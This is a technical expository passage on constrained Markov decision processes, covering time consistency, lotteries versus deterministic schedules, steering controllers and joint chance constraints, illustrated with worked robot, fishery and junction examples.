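Just above b = 0.5, the best deterministic reward drops from 1 to slightly under 0.5, because moving every time becomes infeasible. The randomized optimum changes gradually. Gains on the second scale from runs that start on the right offset losses on the left, and fewer starts on the right mean smaller losses can be offset. An agent tuned for b = 0.5 breaks the constraint at b = 0.6, averaging −0.2 on the second scale. One tuned for b = 0.9 is feasible at b = 0.5 but earns 0.56 instead of 1.

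The pendulum shows the same effect on a larger scale. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity* computes optimal policies for pendulums that mostly start upright, mostly start hanging down, or start anywhere with equal probability. It then tests each policy on 100 other starting distributions drawn at random. The policy for upright starts remains feasible and within 0.01 of the optimum on 33% of them, compared with 1% for the hanging-start policy and 51% for the uniform-start policy. The policy for upright starts usually fails by breaking the energy limit. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little torque to stay there, so this policy can use a lot of torque in states it rarely visits and still have a low average. The average rises when runs begin in those states.

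The designer can avoid this by solving a separate problem for each starting state and letting the policy depend on where it started. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity* notes that this becomes intractable when there are many states. Meeting the constraint from each start separately can also reduce the reward. In the left-right example, a policy that does so must always stay on the left, so it earns only half the achievable reward whenever b is between 0.5 and 1.

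In Beutler and Ross's setting, a stationary policy has the same long-run averages from every starting state. The constraint is therefore equally tight wherever the system begins, and neither problem arises.

### When the plan stops being optimal midway

Under Bellman's principle of optimality, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. Dynamic programming depends on this principle. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a constrained problem can have a unique optimal policy that violates it.

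Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce the example with its numbers. The system may be in bad states at most 12.5% of the time, on average over runs. From the start, half the runs go to a region with no reward, where the system is in a bad state 20% of the time. The other half reach a state y, where the controller chooses between two regions. Region A gives a reward of 10 per step and has few bad states, while region B gives 20 per step and has the system in a bad state 10% of the time. Choosing B gives an overall average of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which exceeds the limit, so the controller has to choose A. But for a system that starts at y, B meets the limit and gives twice the reward, so the policy that is optimal from the start is not optimal from y.

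In Haviv's example, the original plan is stricter than the constraint applied from the later state. A plan can also be looser, as the two-road robot's is once its coin has come up heads. After tails, the plan calls for the slow road, which is worth 4, although a new toss would be worth 7. Suppose the robot solves its problem again after every toss, with the full requirement of 0.90 each time. It is still at the depot with the same two roads, so the best policy is again to toss a fair coin, and the robot never leaves. It earns 7 on average only if it commits to the result of the first toss.

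A controller that replans during a run therefore cannot simply apply the original constraint to its current state. This matters particularly for reach-avoid problems. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that their separate goal and unsafe sets give them the kind of structure Haviv's example relies on. The paper handles the counterexample by recasting the constrained problem as a zero-sum game and using value iteration to compute its Lagrangian, which is the reward with the weighted costs included.

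Chong and colleagues defend a version of Bellman's principle in which the limit changes along the way. In Haviv's example, the runs that never reach y exceed the limit by 7.5 percentage points. Equally many runs reach y, so they must stay 7.5 points below it, at 5%. Region A is the only choice at y that meets this 5% limit, so the original plan is optimal there. Chong and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy satisfies their optimality conditions at the start, the same Lagrange multiplier remains valid at every state the policy reaches, and only the remaining allowance changes. For the two-road robot, the allowed failure probability changes from 0.1 before the toss to 0.2 after heads and 0 after tails, and the planned road is optimal in both cases.

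They concede that this may not satisfy Haviv, since the allowance at y depends on runs that can no longer happen. Their own lottery example strengthens the objection. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average, and a loser who lives modestly is broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, the 99% who lose each leave 10 points of the allowance unused, which together leave the winner with no effective limit. The optimal policy then has the winner squander the money, because winners are so rare that their ruin hardly affects the average.

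Haviv's remedy was to require the limit to hold in every run, with probability one. A policy that meets such a constraint from the start also meets it from every state it reaches. But no policy can then solve Haviv's own example, because half the runs enter the region with 20% bad states whatever the controller does. Chong and colleagues propose constraining only what the controller can influence, here regions A and B. The controller then chooses B both from the start and from y. This removes the inconsistency but raises the overall share of time in bad states to 15%, so it doesn't help an owner who needs the overall average to stay below 12.5%. Imposing the original limit again at every state can also lower the reward. In a two-step example in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, it reduces the expected reward from 1/2 to 0.

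*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes an approach closer to the changing allowance. For a policy that no other policy beats uniformly, it constructs criteria for the later stages under which that policy remains optimal. A designer who can choose the later criteria to fit the policy can therefore often restore consistency. But the owner might not endorse those criteria, and in the lottery winner's case few people would.

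## Lotteries over policies and deterministic schedules as substitutes

The linear program for a constrained problem determines how often the agent should take each action in each state, but not how to achieve those frequencies. The agent can choose an action at random each time it visits a state. It can also use a lottery over policies, drawing one deterministic policy at random before the run and following it to the end. Or it can follow a time-sharing schedule, which alternates between actions or policies in a fixed order and set proportions, without randomness. These methods can often produce the same averages, but they distribute the costs differently over individual runs.

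### A junction passed twice

A robot passes a junction twice in every run. Each time it takes either a fast exit, which adds one unit of wear, or a slow exit, which adds none. The owner allows an expected wear of one unit per run, so the robot can take the fast exit once per run on average. It can toss a fair coin at each pass, toss one fair coin before the run and use the same exit twice, or always alternate between the two exits.

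| Method | Wear 0 | Wear 1 | Wear 2 | Expected wear | Probability of wear at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin at each pass | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| One fair coin before the run | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fast exit first, slow exit second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward depends only on how often the robot takes each exit, the expected reward is also the same for all three. An owner who cares only about averages has no reason to prefer one of them.

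If the owner instead requires that wear be at most 1 with probability at least 0.75, the lottery fails because half its runs have a wear of 2. Separate coins keep wear at or below 1 with probability exactly 0.75, and alternation does so in every run. But if the owner required at least 40% of runs to cause no wear, only the lottery would meet the requirement. Both rules are chance constraints on cumulative cost, and the expected number of times the robot takes each exit doesn't determine whether a policy meets them.

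The differences grow with the number of passes. With 100 passes per run, the lottery gives a total wear of either 0 or 100. A separate coin flip for each pass gives 50 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and alternation gives exactly 50.

### Why the averages agree

An agent that randomizes as it goes could instead make all its random choices before the run. It would draw an action for every situation that might arise, record the results, and look up the relevant entry whenever it had to act. The finished list is a deterministic policy, so the agent has held a lottery over deterministic policies. Every possible run has the same probability as if the agent had randomized along the way. Harold Kuhn proved the corresponding equivalence in 1953 for games whose players never forget what they have seen or done. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum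 (2008) state that every policy in an MDP is a mixture of deterministic policies, which may use the whole history.

At the double junction, the list has one entry for each pass. The four possible lists (fast–fast, fast–slow, slow–fast and slow–slow) each have probability 1/4, which reproduces the first row of the table. Two of them use different exits on the two passes, so they are not stationary. The robot's one-coin lottery covers only the two stationary lists and can never produce a wear of exactly 1. Denardo and colleagues cite an earlier example by Feinberg of the same limitation. Feinberg's example has only two deterministic stationary policies, and no lottery over them gives runs the same probabilities as a randomized stationary policy does.

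If only expected discounted totals matter, however, a lottery over deterministic stationary policies is enough. The flow equations and the condition x ≥ 0 define the set of all occupancy measures. This set is a convex polytope, a region with flat faces and finitely many corners, and its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies. Any policy's occupancy measure is therefore a weighted average of these corners, and the weights can serve as the lottery's probabilities. Since expected rewards and costs are linear in the occupancy measure, the lottery has the same expected totals as the original policy.

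### How many policies the lottery needs

The lottery needs very few deterministic policies, even in a problem with thousands of states. Suppose an optimal policy visits m states and uses j actions in total beyond one per state. Only m + j occupancies are positive, and they satisfy m flow equations, which are independent because of the discount. The occupancy measures that use only these actions therefore form a polytope of dimension j. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point of this polytope is a weighted average of at most j + 1 of its corners, so a lottery over j + 1 deterministic policies suffices.

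The previous section showed that, with K constraints, some optimal policy has j at most K. Some lottery over at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies is therefore optimal. Denardo and colleagues credit this bound to Feinberg and Shwartz's *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*. They strengthen it by showing that the policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. With one constraint, the lottery is over at most two policies, which differ in only one state.

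Their construction assigns probability to one deterministic policy at a time. Suppose a robot passes junctions A and B once each per run, and takes the fast exit with probability 0.6 at A and 0.3 at B. The construction can start with the policy that takes both fast exits and give it probability 0.3, the most it can have without exceeding the required probability at B. The next policy takes the fast exit only at A. It also gets probability 0.3, which brings the total at A to 0.6. The remaining 0.4 goes to the policy that takes neither fast exit. Each policy differs from the previous one at only one junction.

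The lottery produces the same frequency of fast exits at each junction as separate coin tosses, but it links the two choices. The robot takes both fast exits in 30% of runs under the lottery, compared with 18% under separate tosses. If two fast exits in the same run were dangerous, the owner would prefer separate tosses.

Some policies in the ordered list may have weight zero. Denardo and colleagues give an example with two unconnected states, where the agent tosses a fair coin in each state. A lottery that gives weight 0.5 to each of two policies reproduces the occupancies, but these policies differ in both states. Getting from one to the other by changing one state at a time requires an intermediate policy, which has weight zero.

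Similar bounds hold for long-run averages. González Hernández and Villarreal (2009), in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, proved that, under mild conditions, a problem with m constraints has an optimal policy that combines at most m + 1 deterministic ones. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) studies how to schedule updates about several sources under a single limit on how often the system may transmit. The optimal schedule mixes at most two simple deterministic policies, and the paper uses this to speed up its search.

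### The lottery's weights are not the probabilities in each state

At junctions A and B, the robot's chance of drawing a policy that takes the fast exit equals its original chance of taking that exit, because the robot passes each junction once whatever it does. The two probabilities differ when an action affects how often the agent returns to a state.

The difference can be large, as it is for the machine from the second section, which can move only once. With γ = 0.9, moving with probability 1/11 at every step gives occupancies of 0.5 for staying at the first site and 0.05 for moving. The lottery with the same occupancies chooses between always staying and moving at once, each with probability 1/2.

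Denardo and colleagues give a general formula for replacing the random choice in one state y by a lottery. Let x(y,a) be the occupancy of action a in state y under the randomized policy. Let dₐ(y) be the occupancy of y under the policy that always takes a there and is otherwise unchanged. The lottery must then draw that policy with probability

w(a) = x(y,a) / dₐ(y).

The weight w(a) must satisfy w(a) dₐ(y) = x(y,a), because action a occurs in state y only when the lottery has drawn the policy that chooses a there, and that policy has occupancy dₐ(y) in y. For the machine, always staying gives the first site an occupancy of 1, so the weight is 0.5/1 = 1/2. Moving at once gives it an occupancy of 0.1, so the weight is 0.05/0.1 = 1/2.

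Using lottery weights as the probabilities of acting at each step can violate a constraint on time spent at either site. If an engineer computed lottery weights of 1/2 and then programmed the machine to move with probability 1/2 at every step, the occupancy of the first site would be 0.1/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.18, instead of the intended 0.55.

### Time-sharing over a long run

A deterministic schedule can do as well as a randomized policy on long-run averages. Altman and Shwartz (1991) analysed such schedules, which they call action time-sharing, in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*. The linear program gives a target share α(a|s) for each action in each state. The controller counts how often it has taken each action in each state and picks its next action so that the observed shares approach the targets, for example by taking the action whose count is furthest behind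 its target. With targets of one third fast and two thirds slow, this rule repeats the pattern slow, fast, slow.

It isn't obvious that this produces the right overall averages, because the controller fixes only the shares within each state. How often it visits the states depends on chance. The proof compares the number of visits to a state y with a running prediction. At each step, the prediction rises by P(y|x,a), the probability of moving to y from the current state x under the chosen action a. The difference between the two changes by an amount that averages zero given everything that has happened so far. Such a difference grows more slowly than the number of steps, so after division by the number of steps it tends to zero. The long-run frequencies f therefore satisfy

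f(y) = Σₓ Σₐ f(x) α(a|x) P(y|x,a), for every state y.

These are the balance equations of the stationary policy that takes action a in state x with probability α(a|x). Altman and Shwartz, like Ross, assume a unichain model, in which these equations have only one solution that sums to 1. The schedule therefore visits every state as often as the randomized policy does. If there are infinitely many states, they also need a condition that prevents the system from drifting towards ever more distant states.

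The long-run average depends only on the limits of the shares, so early mistakes don't affect it. The controller can therefore deviate for a while, estimating unknown probabilities and correcting its targets as it goes.

The shares must converge, however. Suppose a robot takes the fast road once, the slow road 10 times, the fast road 100 times, the slow road 1,000 times, and so on. The share of fast trips keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%. Altman and Shwartz use a schedule like this as a counterexample. Its swings are so large that each of two competing costs looks ideal if its average is judged only at the most favourable times. They therefore measure each constraint by the highest level to which the average cost keeps returning.

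The controller can also alternate between whole policies. In *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains*, Altman and Shwartz (1993) proposed switching between several deterministic stationary policies whenever the system reaches a predetermined state. The period between consecutive visits to that state is a cycle. As with the lottery, the weights must be chosen carefully, because average cycle length can differ between policies. If cycles last 2 steps on average under one policy and 6 under another, alternating after every cycle spends only a quarter of the time on the first policy. To split the time evenly, the controller must run three cycles of the first for every cycle of the second. For some problems with infinitely many states, such schedules are easy to compute even though no optimal stationary policy is available.

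The methods differ in how quickly the shares approach their targets. Suppose the two-road robot should take the fast road on half its trips. If it flips a fair coin before each trip, the share after n trips has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 trips and 0.005 after 10,000. If it alternates roads, the error is at most 1/(2n). If it picks one road by a single lottery at the beginning, the share is always 0 or 1, so the error stays at 0.5.

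### Steering by the average so far

Alternation controls how often the robot takes the fast road, but failures there are still random, so their number after n trips fluctuates by an amount that grows as √n. A controller can reduce this fluctuation by reacting to the costs incurred so far, an approach called steering. Avner and Mannor (2011), in *Stochastic Bandits with Pathwise Constraints*, trace the idea to three papers from 1986 to 1989. One of them, Ross's *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, also deals with round-robin policies.

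Beutler and Ross had proposed tossing a biased coin at every step to choose between two policies. *Implementation Issues for Markov Decision Processes* (Makowski and Shwartz, 1986) explains that this is difficult in practice because finding the right bias means solving a highly nonlinear equation, which a steering controller never has to do.

*The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2001) illustrates steering with a temperature controller. The controller turns on the cooler when the average temperature so far is too high and the heater when it is too low. It needs only the direction in which each device moves the average.

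The two-road robot can steer in the same way if it survives its failures. It takes the fast road whenever failures make up at most 10% of its trips so far, and otherwise takes the slow road. A failure can bring the total number of failures to less than one above 10% of the trips, and the robot then takes the slow road until the share is back within the limit. The failure rate after n trips therefore exceeds 0.10 by less than 1/n. In 100 trips, the robot fails at most 10 times. If it flipped a fair coin before each trip instead, it would have about a 42% chance of failing more than 10 times. In the long run, the robot following this rule still takes the fast road on half its trips and earns 7 on average.

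Avner and Mannor proved a similar bound for an agent that has to learn the costs. Their application is a radio that chooses repeatedly among transmission settings to maximize throughput while keeping its average power within a limit C. Let ĉ be the average cost after t choices and μ the estimated cost of a setting. The algorithm normally allows a setting only if the projected average stays within the limit:

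(μ + tĉ)/(t + 1) ≤ C, which is the same as ĉ − C ≤ (C − μ)/t.

As long as such a setting exists, the excess is at most a constant divided by t. The paper shows that, after allowing for errors in the estimates, this holds with probability approaching 1. The guarantee excludes an initial learning period and occasional steps when the algorithm has to try a neglected setting.

They simulated a radio with 40 settings over 40,000 cycles, 100 times, and compared steering with a method that kept re-estimating the best random mixture and followed it. In the worst 5% of runs, steering kept clearly closer to the power limit. Its average throughput converged more slowly, which they describe as the tradeoff for strict adherence to the constraint.

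With several limits at once, the controller needs more than two directions in which to steer the average reward. In Mannor and Shimkin's algorithm, the designer specifies a target set of acceptable average reward vectors, such as combinations of temperature and humidity in a greenhouse. Whenever the system returns to a fixed reference state, the controller checks whether the average so far lies in this set. If it doesn't, the controller finds the direction to the nearest acceptable point. Until the next return, it follows a policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the separate rewards, with the weights given by that direction. A finite number of directions is enough to bring the average as close to the target set as desired. Mannor and Shimkin used nine in a greenhouse simulation, though fewer would have sufficed for the run they show. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run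 Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) uses a related scheme that updates the weights after each return to a reference state, and proves that the long-run average converges to the target set.

### Where schedules fail

A schedule works by averaging over several trips, so it can't help an owner who needs only one. For a single trip, only a random draw between the two roads gives a success probability of 0.90 and an expected value of 7.

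Irreversible choices cause the same problem within a long run. The machine that can move only once cannot alternate between its two sites, so no deterministic schedule splits its long-run average evenly, as a lottery between staying and moving does. This is why Mannor and Shimkin assume that the system keeps returning to its reference state within a time whose mean and variance are bounded. Without such returns, the controller may be unable to correct its average.

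*Achieving target state-action frequencies in multichain average-reward Markov decision processes* (2002) covers systems like the machine, where a single stationary policy cannot always match a given set of long-run frequencies. Its solution uses one stationary policy for an initial period and another afterwards.

The lottery splits the machine's time evenly between the sites only on average across runs, not within any single run. *Markov Decision Processes with sample path constraints* studies the stricter requirement that the long-run average cost be below the limit with probability one. If each step at the second site costs 1 and the limit is slightly above 0.5, the lottery's expected average cost is below the limit, but the average cost exceeds it in half of all runs. The two requirements are equivalent for some classes of MDPs, but in many others they lead to different feasible and optimal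 policies.

Discounting also interferes with schedules because it gives early steps more weight. Suppose a robot chooses between two roads at every step of an endless run, with γ = 0.9. If it alternates and starts with the fast road, the discounted share of fast trips is 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.526. If it starts with the slow road, the share is about 0.474. If the share is limited to 0.5, the first schedule exceeds the limit and the second uses the fast road less than the limit allows.

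A less regular timetable can reach 0.5 exactly. At each step, the robot takes the fast road if that step's discounted weight still fits into the remaining budget. With γ = 0.9, it takes the fast road six times, the slow road five times, the fast road once more, and then the slow road for almost sixty steps. This works whenever γ is at least 1/2, because the later steps together then weigh at least as much as the current one and can use up whatever budget remains. With γ = 0.4, no timetable gives 0.5. The first step alone has weight 0.6, so the share is at least 0.6 if the robot starts on the fast road and at most 0.4 if it starts on the slow one.

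Even when an exact timetable exists, it suits only one discount factor. The timetable above puts nearly all its fast trips at the beginning, so after a few hundred steps its undiscounted share of fast trips is far below one half. Flipping a fair coin at each step gives an expected share of one half under any discount factor.

Finally, other people can learn a schedule. Suppose a thief can wait on one of the two roads each day. If the robot alternates, a thief who knows the pattern meets it every day. If the robot chooses a road by a single lottery and keeps to it, the thief can learn which road by watching for one day. If the robot flips a fair coin before each trip, even a thief who knows this meets it on only half the days on average. Mannor and Shimkin's framework shows the same difference. It includes an opponent who influences both the rewards and the next state, and it lets the controller's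 policy choose actions at random. Without an opponent, all the controller's steering policies can be deterministic.

A schedule can also fail this way without an opponent. If heavy lorries use the fast road on odd days, a robot that also uses it on odd days will have more accidents than you would expect from the road's average accident rate. Independent coin tosses aren't correlated with such patterns, whether or not the designer knew about them.

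### Sharing across a fleet or across episodes

An owner with many robots can assign each one a fixed road instead of having it toss a coin. If 50 of 100 robots always take the fast road and the other 50 always take the slow one, the fleet earns an average of 7 per trip and the expected number of failures is 10 a day, the same as if every robot tossed a coin. The result on lotteries implies that a discounted problem with one constraint needs at most two versions of the robots' software, which can be chosen to act differently in only one state.

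The fixed split hardly makes the number of failures more predictable. Its standard deviation is about 2.8 a day, compared with 3 when each robot tosses its own coin, because most of the variation comes from the fast road. The number would be much less predictable if one toss decided for the whole fleet. The expected number of failures would still be 10, but there would be about 20 on some days and none on others, with a standard deviation of about 10. This could happen by accident if a central server drew one policy each morning and sent it to every robot.

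With a fixed split, all the failures also fall on the same 50 robots and their customers. The owner can spread the failures by rotating the robots between the roads if the robots are interchangeable.

Successive runs can share a budget in a similar way. At the double junction, the lottery and the separate coins perform differently under a limit on the wear of each run. The choice of method matters much less if the owner instead limits the total wear over 100 runs to 120, when the expected total is 100 under each method. If the robot holds a new lottery before each run, it exceeds this limit with a probability of about 2%. The probability is about 0.2% with a separate coin at each pass, and zero with alternation.

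Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, study such shared budgets for an agent that must learn how its environment works. In one of their settings, the agent must not exceed a fixed budget B over N episodes. Their algorithm plans each episode with an expected cost of at most (1 − ε)B/N, which holds back a fraction ε of the budget as a margin for error. To show that such a plan always exists, they construct a lottery in which the agent, before the episode, chooses with probability 1 − ε to follow the best policy for the full budget and otherwise does nothing for the whole episode.

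The margin has to cover the agent's accumulated errors, which Brantley and colleagues show grow at most roughly as √N. If the budget grows in proportion to N, the fraction held back shrinks roughly as 1/√N. With high probability the agent stays within the budget, and its average reward per episode approaches the optimum. Brantley and colleagues also show that no policy that always respects the total budget can earn more than the best policy that respects it in expectation, so their guarantee also holds when the agent is compared with policies that always respect the budget.

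A lottery is also useful after learning ends. For limits on expected cost per episode, Brantley and colleagues bound the excess cost averaged over all the policies the agent has used so far. The agent can carry this guarantee into future use by drawing one of those policies with equal probability and following it for an episode. The lottery's expected reward and cost equal the averages over the learning period, so the same bounds apply.

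## Probability thresholds: reaching a goal and staying within a budget, 2000s to 2026

Policies with the same expected cost can stay within a budget in very different shares of runs, so an owner who cares about those shares has to limit a probability instead of an average. Two such limits can look alike but differ greatly in difficulty. "At least 90% of runs reach the dock without hitting anyone" is a reach-avoid constraint. It becomes an ordinary expected total if the agent remembers one extra bit, because all that matters is whether a run got there and whether anything went wrong on the way. "At least 90% of runs use no more than 5 units of battery" is a chance constraint on cumulative cost. It depends on each run's total battery use, so the agent has to keep track of its remaining budget, which can take an enormous number of values.

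### One bit of memory

The reward that the first section used for reach-avoid constraints works only if a run that enters the unsafe set never leaves it. A real robot may cross a forbidden area and come out again, and its position then no longer shows that the run has failed. The remedy is to add a bit b to the state. It starts at 1 if the starting state is safe, and after each step

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ if the new state is safe, and 0 otherwise.

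After the last step N, the bit is 1 in exactly those runs that were safe throughout, so

Pr(the whole run is safe) = E[b_N].

The right side is an expected total whose only term comes at the end. The linear program over occupancies therefore also applies to the enlarged model, whose states are the pairs (s,b), and its solutions can again require random choices.

Suppose a robot crosses a yard and then a hall. In the yard it strays into an unsafe area with probability 0.1, whatever it does. In the hall it can go the long way round, which is safe and costs 5, or take a short cut, which costs 1 but crosses another unsafe area. The owner wants the lowest average cost with at least 72% of runs safe throughout. If the run is still safe after the yard, the robot should take the long way with probability 0.8, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the run has already failed, the long way can't help meet the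 requirement, so the robot should take the short cut.

| What the robot may use | Best feasible policy in the hall | Share of safe runs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bit nor coin | always the long way | 0.90 | 5.00 |
| The bit | long way only if still safe | 0.90 | 4.60 |
| A coin | long way with probability 0.8 | 0.72 | 4.20 |
| Both | long way with probability 0.8 if still safe, otherwise the short cut | 0.72 | 3.88 |

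Etessami and colleagues worked out the linear program for finite models that have neither a discount nor a fixed horizon. Their unknowns y(s,a) are the expected numbers of times that the agent takes action a in state s before it reaches a target. For every state s′ that is not a target,

Σₐ y(s′,a) = μ(s′) + Σₛ Σₐ P(s′|s,a) y(s,a).

These are the flow equations without γ. An agent that enters a target stays there, so the expected number of entries equals the probability of reaching it. Each requirement is therefore a lower limit on a sum of unknowns.

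Expected counts can be infinite without a discount, so Etessami and colleagues first delete every state from which no target can be reached. They then show that any policy that meets the requirements can be changed to have some chance of reaching a target from every remaining state. Under a stationary policy with this property, every run eventually ends in a target or a deleted state, so the counts are finite. If any policy reaches the targets with the required probabilities, some randomized stationary policy does too, and the program finds it in polynomial time.

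This is compatible with the three-state example of Omidi and colleagues, where every stationary policy did badly. Their example limited the probability of ever being unsafe, and an agent can meet such a limit by waiting forever without reaching any target.

An owner who hasn't settled on thresholds may want to see the whole trade-off curve between two targets. Etessami and colleagues prove that the number of corners on this curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, so no algorithm can always list them in polynomial time. But an algorithm can approximate the curve to within any chosen factor 1 + ε in time polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε.

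### Searching for the price of a safe run

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, used the safety bit for systems with continuous states and actions and a fixed number of steps N. Their controller has to minimize its expected cost while the whole run stays in a safe set with probability at least α. They put a price λ ≥ 0 on safety and solve the dual problem

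maximize over λ: min over π of { E[cost] + λ(α − Pr(safe)) }.

For a fixed λ, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP in which a safe run earns λ at the end. A backward recursion solves it:

J_N(x,b) = ℓ_N(x) − λb,

J_k(x,b) = min over u of { ℓ_k(x,u) + E[J_{k+1}(x′,b′)] }.

x is the state, u the control input, and ℓ_k the cost of step k. The recursion omits the constant λα, which doesn't affect the choice of input. If the inputs form a compact set and the costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the input, the result is a deterministic policy that depends only on the time, the state and the bit.

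As λ rises, neither the safety nor the cost of this policy ever falls. Schmid and colleagues can therefore find the critical λ by bisection. They start from zero and an upper value that is certain to produce a safe enough policy, test the midpoint, and keep the half that contains the critical value. The upper value is

λ_max = (C_safest − C_cheapest)/(V_safest − α),

where C is the expected cost and V the probability of safety of the safest and cheapest policies. At the end they have a policy just below the required safety and one just above it. They draw the safer one before the run with probability

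p = (α − V_low)/(V_high − V_low).

In the yard and hall, λ_max = (4.6 − 1)/(0.9 − 0.72) = 20. At λ = 10 and λ = 5 the robot takes the long way in every run that is still safe, and at λ = 2.5 it always takes the short cut. The search converges to 4, the extra cost of the long way. At that point the safety jumps from 0 to 0.9, skipping the required 0.72. The lottery therefore draws the safer policy with probability 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and the short cut otherwise, for an average cost of 0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.88, as before. In general, after M halvings the lottery's cost exceeds the optimum by at most λ_max/(4 × 2ᴹ). With λ_max = 20, ten halvings bring this bound below 0.005.

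The proof that two policies are enough uses the same geometry as the two roads. Lotteries fill the convex hull of the points for the deterministic policies, and a constrained optimum lies on the edge of the hull, where two policies always suffice. Schmid and colleagues state that a lottery over two policies can produce any point of the hull, which is too strong for a model with only three deterministic policies, because a point inside their triangle needs all three. If the edge is strictly curved, each point on it belongs to a single deterministic policy and the controller needs no lottery. This can happen when the inputs are continuous, because the controller can then adjust its caution gradually.

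The bisection reaches the exact optimum only in the limit. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with two linear programs. The first solves for the critical value of λ together with the values J. The second finds two of the policies that are optimal at this λ, the one with the lowest expected cost and the safest one, and the controller chooses between them at random. For finite models the result is exact. The paper also handles reach-avoid constraints by replacing the bit with a variable that takes three values: 1 while the run is safe but has not reached the goal, 2 once it has succeeded, and 0 once it has failed.

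### Whole runs and single steps

Schmid and colleagues use a joint constraint, which limits the probability that the system is ever unsafe during the run. A stagewise constraint limits the probability of being unsafe at each step separately. Suppose one vehicle has a 1% chance of being unsafe at each of 20 steps, independently, and a second is unsafe at every step in 1% of runs and at no step in the others. Both meet a stagewise limit of 1%, but the first is safe for the whole run with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and the second with probability 0.99. Schmid and colleagues consider the joint constraint more meaningful for tasks of fixed length. For endless tasks, designers often use stagewise limits because the probability of never being unsafe is usually zero.

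Many methods replace the joint probability with a sum, using Boole's inequality:

Pr(unsafe at some step) ≤ Σₖ Pr(unsafe at step k).

The sum is 0.20 for both vehicles. This is close to the true value of 0.18 for the first vehicle, but twenty times the true value for the second. The sum is the expected number of unsafe steps, so using it is the cautious substitution from the first section. In the yard and hall, the sum may be at most 0.28. The yard uses 0.10 of this, and the remaining 0.18 allows the short cut in 18% of all runs, so the average cost is 4.28 instead of 3.88. The robot gains nothing from remembering what happened in the yard, because a short cut adds the same amount to the sum in failed runs as in safe ones.

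A larger penalty doesn't remove this error. Schmid and colleagues compare two policies that have the same cost before penalties, for a task with three penalized steps. The first becomes unsafe at the start with probability 0.1 and stays unsafe, while the second becomes unsafe at the last step with probability 0.2. With a penalty of λ per unsafe step, the expected penalty is 0.3λ for the first policy and 0.2λ for the second. The method therefore ranks the second policy higher at every λ > 0, although that policy is twice as likely to become unsafe.

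They compared their method with one that Ono, Pavone and colleagues published in 2015, which penalizes every unsafe step. In the first test, a unicycle moves 3 units per step in a chosen direction while random disturbances push it off course. Its cost at each of 20 steps is its squared distance from the origin. With both methods tuned to a safety of 0.9, the average cost was 7,260 with the safety bit and 7,580 with step penalties. The difference comes from failed runs, in which the unicycle leaves the forbidden area as fast as it can under step penalties but continues along the lowest-cost path with the safety bit.

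The gap was wider in a second test, in which the cheapest states were forbidden. At a required safety of 0.6, the costs were 4,122 with the bit and 5,822 with step penalties. At 0.1, they were 1,522 and 4,113. Part of the gap at 0.1 arises because the older method also uses Boole's inequality to estimate how safe its policies are. When Schmid and colleagues measured the safety of the step-penalty policies exactly, they found that one costing 3,330 met the 0.1 requirement.

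The last test was to maximize a fishery's catch over 100 periods while keeping at least 13 units of fish with probability 0.75. Below 13 units, the stock almost never recovers. The safety-bit policy caught 130.13 units on average, and the step-penalty policy caught 121.69. The safety-bit policy fishes harder early on and, if the stock collapses, catches whatever is left. The step-penalty policy fishes cautiously until near the end, then fishes the stock to collapse when few periods remain in which to incur penalties.

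### Violations on purpose

Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies under joint constraints can be "controversial". When every safe action has a high cost, the best policy may choose actions that will probably violate the constraint. In the yard and hall example, 28% of runs fail. In 10% of all runs, the robot fails through bad luck in the yard, and it also enters a second unsafe area. In the other 18%, the robot was still safe when it took the short cut.

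They conclude that the formulation suits tasks that restart from the same state many times and in which a constraint no longer matters once a run has violated it. A probe that is lost at its first collision meets the second condition, but a warehouse robot does not if it could go on to hit a second worker. Step penalties discourage repeated violations but can have odd effects, as in the fishery example. To address both concerns, an owner could limit both the probability of failure and the expected number of unsafe steps, which adds one more constraint to the linear program and possibly one more random choice to the policy.

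### Goals written in temporal logic

Some instructions, such as "visit A and B again and again, and never enter C", need more than one bit of memory. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) covers all ω-regular properties, which are the properties of endless runs that a finite automaton can check. They include everything expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard language for specifying how software should behave over time. The automaton's current state replaces the safety bit. The agent maximizes the probability that one property holds, while a second must hold with probability at least p.

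Their first example shows why a separate constraint is useful. Action a is always safe and reaches the target half the time. Action b leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.4 but is more likely than a to reach the target safely. An agent that maximizes the probability of safe success therefore always chooses b and reaches an unsafe state in 40% of runs. If at least 90% of runs must avoid the unsafe state, the best policy chooses b with probability 1/4 and a otherwise. No single ω-regular objective can require this randomization, because without constraints some deterministic policy is always optimal for such an objective.

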